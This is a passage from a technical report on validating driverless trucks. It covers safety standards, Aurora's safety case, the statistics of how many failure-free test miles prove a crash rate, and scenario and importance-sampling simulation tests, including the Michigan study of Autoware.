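### Turning a criterion into a test

A validation target is a pass mark for a particular test, chosen so that a pass shows the system meets its acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 illustrates this with automatic emergency braking. The hazard is braking for no reason, which could cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. The acceptance criterion is that these collisions happen no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

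To find the human rate, engineers divide the total distance driven by the number of rear-end collisions. Suppose drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 1.5 million such collisions, or one every 2 million miles. With a safety factor of two, the system may brake falsely no more than once in 4 million miles. The validation target sets how far the test cars must drive, and how many false alarms they may have, to support that figure statistically.

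Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison overstates the danger by treating every false braking event as a collision, when most will not cause one. But they also note that the human rate includes collisions that emergency braking could never prevent, so the limit allows the system more false alarms than its benefits justify.

Engineers repeat the calculation for each hazardous behaviour, so they must divide the acceptable risk among the behaviours, a problem British regulators also faced with Concorde. False braking, late braking and sudden lane changes can all cause rear-end collisions. If a developer allowed each of them to cause rear-end collisions at the full human rate, the truck could have three times as many as human drivers do and still meet every criterion.

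The method also becomes impractical as automation increases. Emergency braking activates only occasionally, but an ADS makes every driving decision, and its testing must rule out fatal crashes, which are far rarer than rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the same derivation would require an infeasible amount of driving. They also assessed proposed methods for reducing the required distance and found significant gaps in all of them. None could fully replace test driving on real roads.

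### The additions for machine learning and automated driving

ISO has since published two documents closer to what a driverless truck needs. Neither is a full international standard. ISO publishes documents of this kind while a subject is still developing, so that engineers have something to work from.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including trained networks. Developers first work out what the vehicle's safety goals require of the network. For example, the goal of not hitting stopped vehicles might require the network to detect them at 600 feet, in daylight and darkness, without missing more than a few frames in a row. Developers then specify what the training and test data must contain, check that the data meets the specification, look for conditions in which the network's outputs are inadequate, and monitor the network in use. This process resembles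 the learning assurance that EASA proposes for aircraft.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds no accuracy threshold. A developer chooses one and argues that it is strict enough for the vehicle's safety goals. The document also has no rule against using trained networks in the most critical functions, whereas EASA's initial policy excludes them.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of complete driving systems at levels 3 and 4. How much road testing these systems need is unsettled. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the document which suggested that a Level 3 system needs "a similar amount of real-world test driving" to a current Level 2 system. That amount is practical, but completing it without incident provides no stronger statistical evidence for a Level 3 system than for a Level 2 system, even though Level 3 failures are more dangerous because no driver is supervising.

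### UL 4600 and the safety case

A developer who followed all of these documents would have hazard ratings, hardware calculations, data specifications and test results, but no overall reason to believe the truck is safe. A safety case is meant to provide that reason through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) also requires the argument to be valid and easy to understand, which is difficult when it rests on thousands of documents.

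Other industries adopted safety cases well before carmakers did. *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (Lieu, 2021) traces them to the 1990 inquiry into the fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Railways, the British military and the nuclear industry followed. ISO 26262 brought them to road vehicles in 2011, but only for malfunctions.

UL 4600 extended the safety case to the whole of an autonomous vehicle in 2020. The standard comes from Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, and Koopman led the work on it. It lists many hazards and other topics that a safety case must address, and a developer who thinks an item doesn't apply must explain why. An assessor independent of the people who wrote the case then checks how thorough it is.

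UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe tests with pass marks. A developer could conform to it with a weak acceptance criterion, as long as the safety case stated and defended that criterion. The standard also deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes with a human supervisor aboard, as Beuse and Lieu (2023) note in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*. Both worked at Aurora, which had to write its own claims for that stage.

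### One claim in Aurora's safety case

Aurora (2021) published the top four levels of claims in the framework it uses to build its safety cases. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five principles support this claim. The vehicle must be safe in normal operation, when something fails, and under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also keep fixing the problems it finds and be trustworthy.

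The claims below lead from the top of the framework down to the neural networks that interpret sensor data. The numbered claims come from *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), a reprint of the framework in the Chinese electronics journal 电子技术应用.

1. The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. They are acceptably safe in normal operation (G1).
3. They perform acceptably within their ODD (G1.2).
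4. Each of their subsystems does so (G1.2.3).
5. The perception system does so (G1.2.3.1).
6. The machine learning used for perception does so (G1.2.3.1.4).

This structure prevents a developer from skipping a step. Besides the last claim, the developer must show that the sensors supply correct and current data, that the perception system is robust, and that its performance suits the ODD. If the evidence for any of these claims is missing, the developer has not shown that perception works, however good the networks are.

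But every claim in the chain depends on the word "acceptable", which the published framework does not define. To check the last claim, an outsider would need to know how often the networks miss people and obstacles at each distance, in darkness and in rain, and what miss rates Aurora has decided are acceptable. The framework also includes a claim that potentially harmful events occur less often than a target, but the target is not public.

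Beuse and Lieu defend wording claims broadly. For example, Aurora does not name particular standards in its claims, so that it can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. This makes the framework easier to maintain, but it also makes a claim harder to prove wrong, because the company can change what counts as meeting it.

Aurora's 2025 report describes the kind of evidence that could support the claim about machine learning. When a truck encounters debris, specialists label what it was and whether it was moving, and engineers run new versions of the perception software on the same recording to check whether they detect it. Aurora uses test tracks to stage situations that are too rare to record on public roads, such as people lying in the road at different angles. These tests are sensible, but the report does not include the results.

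### How Aurora decides that a case is complete

A safety case contains only the claims that apply to a particular use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator aboard and almost 500 for driving without one. Claims about hiring and training the operator don't apply when the cab is empty, but new ones do, such as the claim that the truck can stop safely by itself after a fault.

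Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which gathers evidence until it believes the claim holds. The company assesses the evidence, and a Safety Review Board of its own senior leaders and executives approves or rejects the case. If the truck fails a requirement in testing, the company can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the board can accept the risk as it is. A "closed" safety case may therefore include known failures that the board judged tolerable.

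Kodiak's safety case for driverless long-haul trucking was 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That percentage measures how much of the work is finished, not how safe the trucks are. If the safety case had 500 claims and Kodiak counted them equally, 35 would still be open. Those could all be about training records, or they could include the claim that the truck detects stopped vehicles in time.

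Aurora was at a similar stage in January 2025, when only a few claims in its safety case remained open, according to *Aurora Informational Report* (Beuse, 2025). Aurora's board had the authority to declare the case complete. That spring the company closed the case and began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston, according to *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* (Awan, 2025). But a couple of weeks later its manufacturing partner, the truck maker Paccar, asked for an observer to return to the cab, according to *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (Transport Topics, 2026).

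### What the 2025 report discloses and leaves out

The report describes in detail where and how the trucks drive. They cruise at 65 mph, and at launch they could operate without a driver in sustained winds of up to 25 mph. One of their lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) can track objects more than 450 metres away, a distance a truck covers in about 15 seconds at cruising speed. Remote staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it.

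Aurora studied fatal collisions involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022 and found 29 crashes in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started it. It recreated them in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented all 29. This is good evidence that the system avoids some serious human mistakes, but it can't show how often the system would make mistakes of its own, because a human driver started every crash in the sample.

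Aurora leaves out several things an outside reviewer would need. It states that it will set "an acceptable level of performance" before any driverless launch, but does not give the level or the principle behind it. It doesn't list the risks its board accepted. It describes the metrics it monitors, but not their values or the thresholds that would trigger action. It also reports no outside review of the safety case itself.

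The outside audit that Aurora commissioned covered only its safety management system, which is the set of procedures for reporting hazards, assigning responsibility and making decisions about risk. In 2024 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD spent two months on the audit, interviewed staff and concluded that Aurora exceeded the industry's guidance. Good procedures make a company more likely to find a dangerous fault, but an auditor can approve them without testing whether the truck recognises a person at night.

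Beuse and Lieu write that every company building this technology should openly share its safety case. Aurora has published more than it has to, but no one else can check its conclusion from just an outline of claims and a general report.

### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually know what it is supposed to conclude. Their employer built the product and wants to sell it, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe and have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't. A safety case with hundreds of claims and thousands of documents can look thorough and still leave out an important fault.

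The classic example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe. The Ministry of Defence had accepted the safety case the year before, and the work on that safety case should have identified the danger.

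The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared it, presented the work as finished when more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage authors to look for dangers.

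Some laws now make safety cases compulsory. Beuse and Lieu argue against this out of a similar concern, that companies would fill in the required boxes and stop examining their own work honestly. The Nimrod safety case partly supports them, since military rules required it. But a company preparing to launch a product is under pressure to reach a convenient conclusion even when its safety case is voluntary, and without a requirement nobody outside the company has the right to see the evidence.

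### Independent review and safety performance indicators

Defenders of safety cases answer that someone other than the author should look for flaws. This works only if the reviewer has the time, expertise and authority to reject the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

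Aurora's arrangements are weaker than aircraft certification because the company's executives, rather than a regulator, make the final decision. Its external Safety Advisory Board meets the company every month and includes a former head of NHTSA and a former president of IIHS, who could recognise a bad argument but can only give advice.

The other safeguard is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that UL 4600 connects to a particular claim in the safety case so that it can show if the claim is false. Suppose a developer claims that its trucks brake hard without good reason no more than once in 100,000 miles. In 500,000 miles, the fleet should have no more than about five such events. If it has 12, chance is a poor explanation, because a fleet at the claimed rate would have 12 or more in only about one of every 180 stretches of 500,000 miles. The developer then has to reopen the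 claim, even if the original argument was convincing.

Aurora uses hard braking as an example too, and investigates if the rate rises above what its past experience would suggest. Its other indicators include reaction times, system faults and the distance trucks keep from other road users. Such events are much more common than deaths, so they can reveal a problem before anyone is killed. But they are useful only if they are connected to real crashes, and a developer that keeps its thresholds private can loosen them without anyone noticing.

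### Aviation and road practice compared

The two industries use many of the same engineering methods, but a US truck developer can set its own limit and judge its own evidence.

| | Aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition | One in 100 million hours for hardware failures that violate a level D safety goal; the developer chooses the acceptance criterion for other risks |
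| What it covers | Failures of the aircraft's systems, on the assumption that a trained crew responds correctly | Malfunctions (ISO 26262), inadequate performance and foreseeable misuse (ISO 21448), and the completeness of the whole safety argument (UL 4600) |
| Who checks | The FAA or EASA, before the aircraft enters service | In the United States, the developer or an assessor it hires; in Europe, an approval authority |
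| Conventional software | Development steps that get stricter with the danger, with no calculated failure rate | The same approach, based on integrity levels |
| Learned components | No finished joint standard; EASA will at first accept none where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous | Guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, with no accuracy threshold and no ban on critical uses |

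## How many test miles it takes to prove a crash rate

The most direct way to show that a driverless truck is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. The distance needed depends mostly on how rare the crashes are, and fatal crashes are so rare that a developer can test for years without learning much about them.

### The formula for failure-free miles

Suppose fatal crashes happen at random, at a steady average rate. The number in a given distance then follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is:

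chance of no fatal crashes = e^(−rate × miles)

If a truck would average one fatal crash over the test distance, it has a 37% chance of finishing without any. If it would average two, the chance is 14%, and if it would average three, 5%. A tester who sees no fatal crashes can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced three or more. This gives the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results:

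95% confidence bound = 3 ÷ failure-free miles

Rearranged, the distance needed is 3 divided by the target rate. Crashes involving human-driven large trucks kill 1.62 people per 100 million miles, so a developer would need 185 million miles without a death to show that its trucks do no worse. (Strictly, the formula should count fatal crashes, because one crash can kill several people. That raises the distance only slightly, to 190 million.)

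The 95% confidence level means that a truck no better than the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. The chance that a passing truck is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

Even a truck with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of finishing 185 million miles without a death, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance. If one death occurs, the developer needs 293 million miles in total to support the same claim, and if two occur, 389 million.

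### The RAND results, redone for trucks

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They worked out how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their crash rate. They started from the 2013 US rate for all vehicles, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked three questions, each with a different assumption about the cars.

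If the cars killed nobody during the test, it would take 275 million miles. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so this precision requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have an even chance of proving that they were safer at all, and a test of 11 billion miles would have an 80% chance.

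The table repeats the calculations with the 2024 rates for large trucks.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths, all vehicles (Kalra and Paddock) | Deaths, large trucks | Injury crashes, large trucks | Police-reported crashes, large trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 185 million | 8.1 million | 1.8 million |
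| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 5.9 billion | 260 million | 58 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 7.6 billion | 334 million | 75 million |

The truck distances are shorter because truck crashes cause more deaths per mile driven. Trucks also cover the distance faster. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to complete the first test and about 500 years to complete the third. At 60 mph, 100 trucks would take 3.5 years and 145 years. With 1,000 trucks, the number Aurora's partner hopes to build each year, the first test would take about four months. But a company with 1,000 driverless trucks on the road has already launched its product, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to launch.

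Smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. For cars only 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Over the 7.6 billion test miles in the table, about 99 people would die in crashes involving the trucks, even if the trucks were 20% safer than human drivers.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve, and it hardly affects the 11 billion, because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance. The error is larger for a truck much safer than a human driver. If a truck halved the death rate, the bell curve would give about 760 million miles for an 80% chance of proving an improvement, but an exact Poisson calculation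 gives 1.2 billion.

Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, which makes their distances too short. That rate changes over time, and the official counts behind it miss many minor events. They cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A developer that records every minor crash will look worse than it should against a benchmark built from police reports.

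### What a million miles can show

California requires one million test miles for heavy trucks. If nobody dies in that distance, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. That bound is 185 times the rate for human-driven trucks.

Driving a million miles without a death would not show that a truck is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers would do so 98% of the time, but a truck 100 times as deadly would still have a 20% chance. A death during the test would be stronger evidence that the truck is more dangerous than a human driver, because a truck as safe as a human driver has only a 1.6% chance of being in a fatal crash in that distance. Investigators would still have to establish who caused the crash.

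The California distance is also slightly too short for ordinary crashes. Human-driven trucks average 1.7 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a developer would need to drive 1.8 million miles without a crash to show that its trucks do no worse. To show the same for injury crashes, it would need eight times the California distance.

Google's early test fleet had driven a similar distance, 1.3 million miles, by 2015. Its cars had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. Two injury crashes are compatible with a true injury-crash rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to six times it. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared the fleet with human drivers and concluded that it might have fewer crashes that caused only property damage, but they could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

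A million miles is enough to measure events that happen about once every 10,000 miles or more often. At that rate, the truck would have around 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Depending on the truck, such events might include hard braking, drifting over a lane line, passing too close to another vehicle, losing a sensor or asking remote staff for help. A million miles is also enough to test claims about somewhat rarer events. If a developer claims no more than one needless hard-braking event per 100,000 miles, four or fewer in the million miles would support the claim with 95% confidence.

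Estimating deaths from these events is difficult. Human-driven trucks have about 23 injury crashes for every fatal one, so a fall in human drivers' injury crashes is a reasonable sign that deaths will fall too. An AI might have a different ratio. If it avoided nearly all low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to see a stopped vehicle at 65 mph, it could have a very low injury-crash rate but a higher death rate than human drivers.

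### Why miles with a safety driver count differently

Developers do most early testing with a trained driver aboard, so each time the driver intervenes, they have to work out what the truck would have done otherwise. They simulate this from the recorded data, and may also have to simulate how other drivers would have responded.

The result depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with 20 interventions and no injury crashes. A developer that ignored the interventions would report a confidence bound of 3 injury crashes per million miles, whatever the interventions prevented. The bound is also 3 if engineers conclude that none of them prevented an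 injury crash, but it rises to 4.7 if they conclude that one did and to 7.8 if three did.

Counting every intervention as a crash would be just as misleading, because a cautious driver often takes over when the software would have worked safely. Miles driven with an empty cab avoid this problem. They also test functions a driver would otherwise perform, such as stopping safely after a fault. But if only 500,000 of a million test miles had an empty cab, those miles alone would give an upper bound of 600 deaths per 100 million miles.

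### The older results for critical software

Two papers from 1993 had already shown that testing could not prove failure rates as low as aviation demands. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be about 114 years.

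They also found no shortcut in fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can't easily rule out shared failures. Butler and Finelli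 describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, uses Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system:

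chance of no failure in the next t hours = hours already run without failure ÷ (hours already run + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing a billion, which would take one machine 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from debugging. When testers increased the total running time of a command-and-control system almost twelvefold, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often.

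These results are less restrictive for trucks, because the human benchmark is about a thousand times looser than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The table shows the results of the same 95% formula for limits stated per hour.

| Limit | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running nonstop | 1,000 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes involving human-driven large trucks, at 60 mph | 0.97 in 1 million | 3.1 million | 353 years | 4 months |
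| ISO 26262 target for level D hardware | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A large fleet could thus demonstrate human-level safety in service. Each tenfold improvement a regulator demanded would multiply the required distance by ten, so proving a truck ten times safer than a human driver would take 1.85 billion miles without a death.

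Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic argument still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but testers had to show that the simulation was realistic and would detect a failure. They also rejected others' assumption that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence is available.

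### What prior evidence can add

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that a developer needs some source of confidence besides test miles before mass deployment. They use a model that breaks a crash into more common steps: a hazard appears, the vehicle overlooks it or responds badly, and the hazard does not resolve itself. If a truck met 10 hazards an hour, overlooked one in 100,000, and crashed in a tenth of those cases, it would crash once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can estimate each of these three numbers with much less driving than they would need to count crashes, although the resulting crash rate is only as reliable as the model.

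Conservative Bayesian inference combines such prior evidence with test results. It uses only the beliefs that an assessor can justify and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Salako and Muhammad apply it to individual software decisions, but the same formula works for miles.

1. The assessor chooses the claim to test, that the truck's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.62 per 100 million miles.
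2. From evidence gathered before the road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the truck meets a stricter engineering target of 0.162, a tenth of the human rate.
3. The assessor takes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. The 90% goes to a truck exactly at 0.162, because a better truck would be more likely to produce a clean record. The other 10% goes to a truck only just worse than 1.62, because among the trucks that fail the claim, this one is the most likely to get through the test by luck.
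4. The truck drives 51 million miles without a death. A truck at 0.162 had a 92% chance of doing this, and a truck at 1.62 had a 44% chance.
5. The assessor updates the belief. The new confidence is 0.9 × 0.92 ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%.

The prior evidence has cut the required distance from 185 million miles to 51 million and is now the most important part of the argument. If the assessor starts at 80% confidence instead of 90%, the truck needs 107 million miles. It needs 202 million if the assessor starts at 50%, and none if the assessor starts at 95%. California's million miles would raise a starting confidence of 90% to only 90.1%.

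An assessor therefore needs a good reason for the 90%. Salako and Muhammad suggest drawing on independent test results, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems. To turn expert judgement into probabilities, they recommend formal methods that nuclear engineers have used in risk assessments. If several starting values are defensible, the assessor should show how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

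A developer's good track record gives less evidence that a new system will meet its target than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To reach 90%, a truck developer would need eight earlier systems, all similar to the new one and proven to have met the target. Driverless trucks are too new for any developer to have such a history.

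### When the log leaves out the type of failure

The calculation above assumes a record with no failures. Salako and Muhammad examine the case where software has failed but the log does not show how. Their example is a safety monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre.

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after even one failure it can matter a great deal. In one illustration, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the assessor doesn't know which type of mistake it was, the calculation gives roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the assessor knows the type and has evidence that even a good monitor will sometimes make both types of mistake, the calculation gives about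 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

If the assessor lacks that evidence, no number of correct decisions is enough. The remaining evidence is consistent with the belief that a good monitor makes only one of the two types of mistake. Under that belief, a single mistake of the other type proves that the monitor is not good. An assessor need not hold this extreme belief, but conservative inference has to allow for it because the evidence does not rule it out.

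The calculation that ignores the type of failure can be far too optimistic, even though it also uses worst-case beliefs. Salako and Muhammad propose that an assessor with incomplete logs repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest resulting confidence. They use illustrative numbers and do not convert the monitor's decisions into miles or crashes. A truck company should record more than a count of events. For example, a log of hard braking should show whether there was anything to brake for.

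### Assumptions that fail on real roads

The mileage formula assumes that every test mile is representative of the miles the truck will drive later. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the Poisson distribution in ISO 21448's example of a test distance requires that the expected number of events grow in proportion to the distance and that no event make another more or less likely. Software changes, new road conditions and events with a shared cause can violate these requirements.

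Developers change their software often, and a new version may have a different failure rate. Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant updates, unless the assessor uses an extended method that accounts for the change. If 100 trucks drove day and night and received new software every three months, each version would cover about 13 million miles. With no deaths, the bound would be 23 deaths per 100 million miles, 14 times the human rate. Adding the miles of earlier versions is reasonable only if the developer can show that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, so even a change meant to improve safety needs new evidence.

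Roads and weather change too. If 1% of a 185-million-mile test is in fog, that is only 1.85 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate in fog is 162 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the bound for the whole test. The overall bound would still be valid for a service that also drives 1% of its miles in fog, but not for a new route where fog is common.

Miles are also not independent when trucks share software and roads. If 50 trucks pass the same badly marked roadworks in one night, they provide much less evidence than 50 trucks in 50 different places, and a fault that affects one may affect them all. A million miles between Dallas and Houston is only about 4,000 trips along the same 240 miles or so.

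Salako and Muhammad calculated how a growing failure-free record affects worst-case confidence when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent. Confidence rises at first, as it would with independent outcomes, but eventually falls and approaches zero, because a very long run without failures can also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout.

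## What simulation and scenario tests can show

Developers can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before launch, so they create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. One way is to run the vehicle through a fixed list of scenarios and record which ones it passes. Another is to put it in simulated traffic, make dangerous events much more frequent than on real roads, and correct the crash count for the difference. Fixed scenarios are simpler to run and explain, but only simulated traffic gives a crash rate.

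### Fixed scenarios with a pass or fail

A scenario starts as a description in words, such as "a car cuts in front of the truck". Engineers turn it into variables, here the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. Each test case sets both, such as a 60-foot gap and a car moving 10 mph slower than the truck. The truck normally passes if it avoids a collision. Engineers can run the case in a simulator or on a closed track with dummies. NHTSA is also planning its own competency tests.

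*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a badly chosen test case can fail a good system or pass a bad one. If another car cuts in so close that no brakes could prevent a collision, the vehicle will fail however good its software is. A vehicle can also pass a green-light test without detecting the light, if it would have driven through at the same speed anyway.

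For some manoeuvres, engineers can calculate the hardest case that is still possible. Suppose a truck needs 10 seconds to reach the point where it joins a 65 mph highway. A car at the speed limit covers 953 feet in that time, so the truck can safely go first only if the car is farther away than that. A truck that passes a test just beyond 953 feet may still fail at larger gaps.

Li and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. They tested eight open-source driving systems on merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. The four systems that use a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving all passed some hard cases but drove unsafely in easier ones, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the cases for the affected manoeuvres. Of the four built from separate modules, only one did this, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases. These were research systems. A commercial truck may be more consistent,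 but its developer would have to test the easy cases to find out.

### Making dangerous events more frequent

Simulated miles are cheap, but realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic. If a truck crashes once in 500,000 encounters with other vehicles, testers need about 50 million simulated encounters to see 100 crashes. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous behaviour more often and giving each resulting crash less weight:

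estimated crash rate = total weight of the runs that end in a crash ÷ number of runs

weight of a run = its probability in real traffic ÷ its probability in the test

Suppose dangerous cut-ins occur in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, and the truck crashes in 1 of every 50. Its true crash rate is then 1 in 500,000 encounters. The testers know how common the cut-ins are, but not how the truck will respond.

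1. They set the simulator so that half of all encounters include a dangerous cut-in.
2. Each of these encounters gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002.
3. They run 10,000 encounters. About 5,000 include a dangerous cut-in, and the truck crashes in about 100 of those.
4. The crashes have a total weight of 100 × 0.0002, or 0.02. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives 2 in a million, which is the true rate of 1 in 500,000.

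The testers have seen 100 crashes in one five-thousandth of the encounters. In a longer simulation, other drivers make many choices, and each run's weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices.

The method works well only if the testers have correctly guessed what is dangerous. Suppose a software fault also makes the truck crash in one of every million ordinary encounters, so that its true rate is 3 in a million. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99.5% chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays at about 2 in a million. If the fault did appear once, that crash would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 202 in a million. The estimates would be correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but any single one could be far off.

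### The Michigan Behavioral Competency Test

In October 2026, University of Michigan researchers published a two-part study that used both kinds of test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, and *Part II* presents the results. An outside evaluator could run both tests without knowing how the software works.

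The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence exam. It tests 14 skills, chosen to cover types of collision that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. To build the cut-in test, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of real driving and calculated how hard the test car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and those that needed more than 7.06 m/s², roughly the limit for a car on a dry road. A loaded tractor-trailer needs more room to stop and could not brake in time in some of the hardest remaining cases, so a truck test would need its own limits.

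The full test has 783 cases. The researchers ran each one three times in simulation, and a single collision was enough to fail the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills and failed these eight:

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
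| Responding to a vehicle that turns left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle that enters a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle that turns right into its path | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

It passed the tests on cut-ins, following another vehicle, vehicles drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at crosswalks, partly blocked lanes and traffic lights. It often did so by being extremely cautious. For example, it overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, which could cause a rear-end collision on a real road.

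Liu and colleagues attach 95% confidence to a pass, but only by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They allow for less similarity around hard cases, but in the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is risky because systems can behave inconsistently, as some did in Li and colleagues' study. Three runs can also miss an occasional failure. A car that crashes in 1 of every 20 attempts at a case has an 86% chance of passing all three.

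### The Michigan Driving Intelligence Test

For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The researchers modelled the surrounding drivers on real driving data. To produce realistic crashes, they made each simulated driver occasionally and briefly overlook a nearby vehicle.

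The test uses importance sampling. At each moment, a program looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies how often human drivers make each possible move by the chance that the move would lead to a collision. It then makes dangerous moves more frequent for that vehicle and leaves the other vehicles' behavior unchanged. The program estimates the chance of a collision using a model of a human driver instead of the system under test, so it concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people. A fault peculiar to the software could therefore be as hard to find as the one in the example above.

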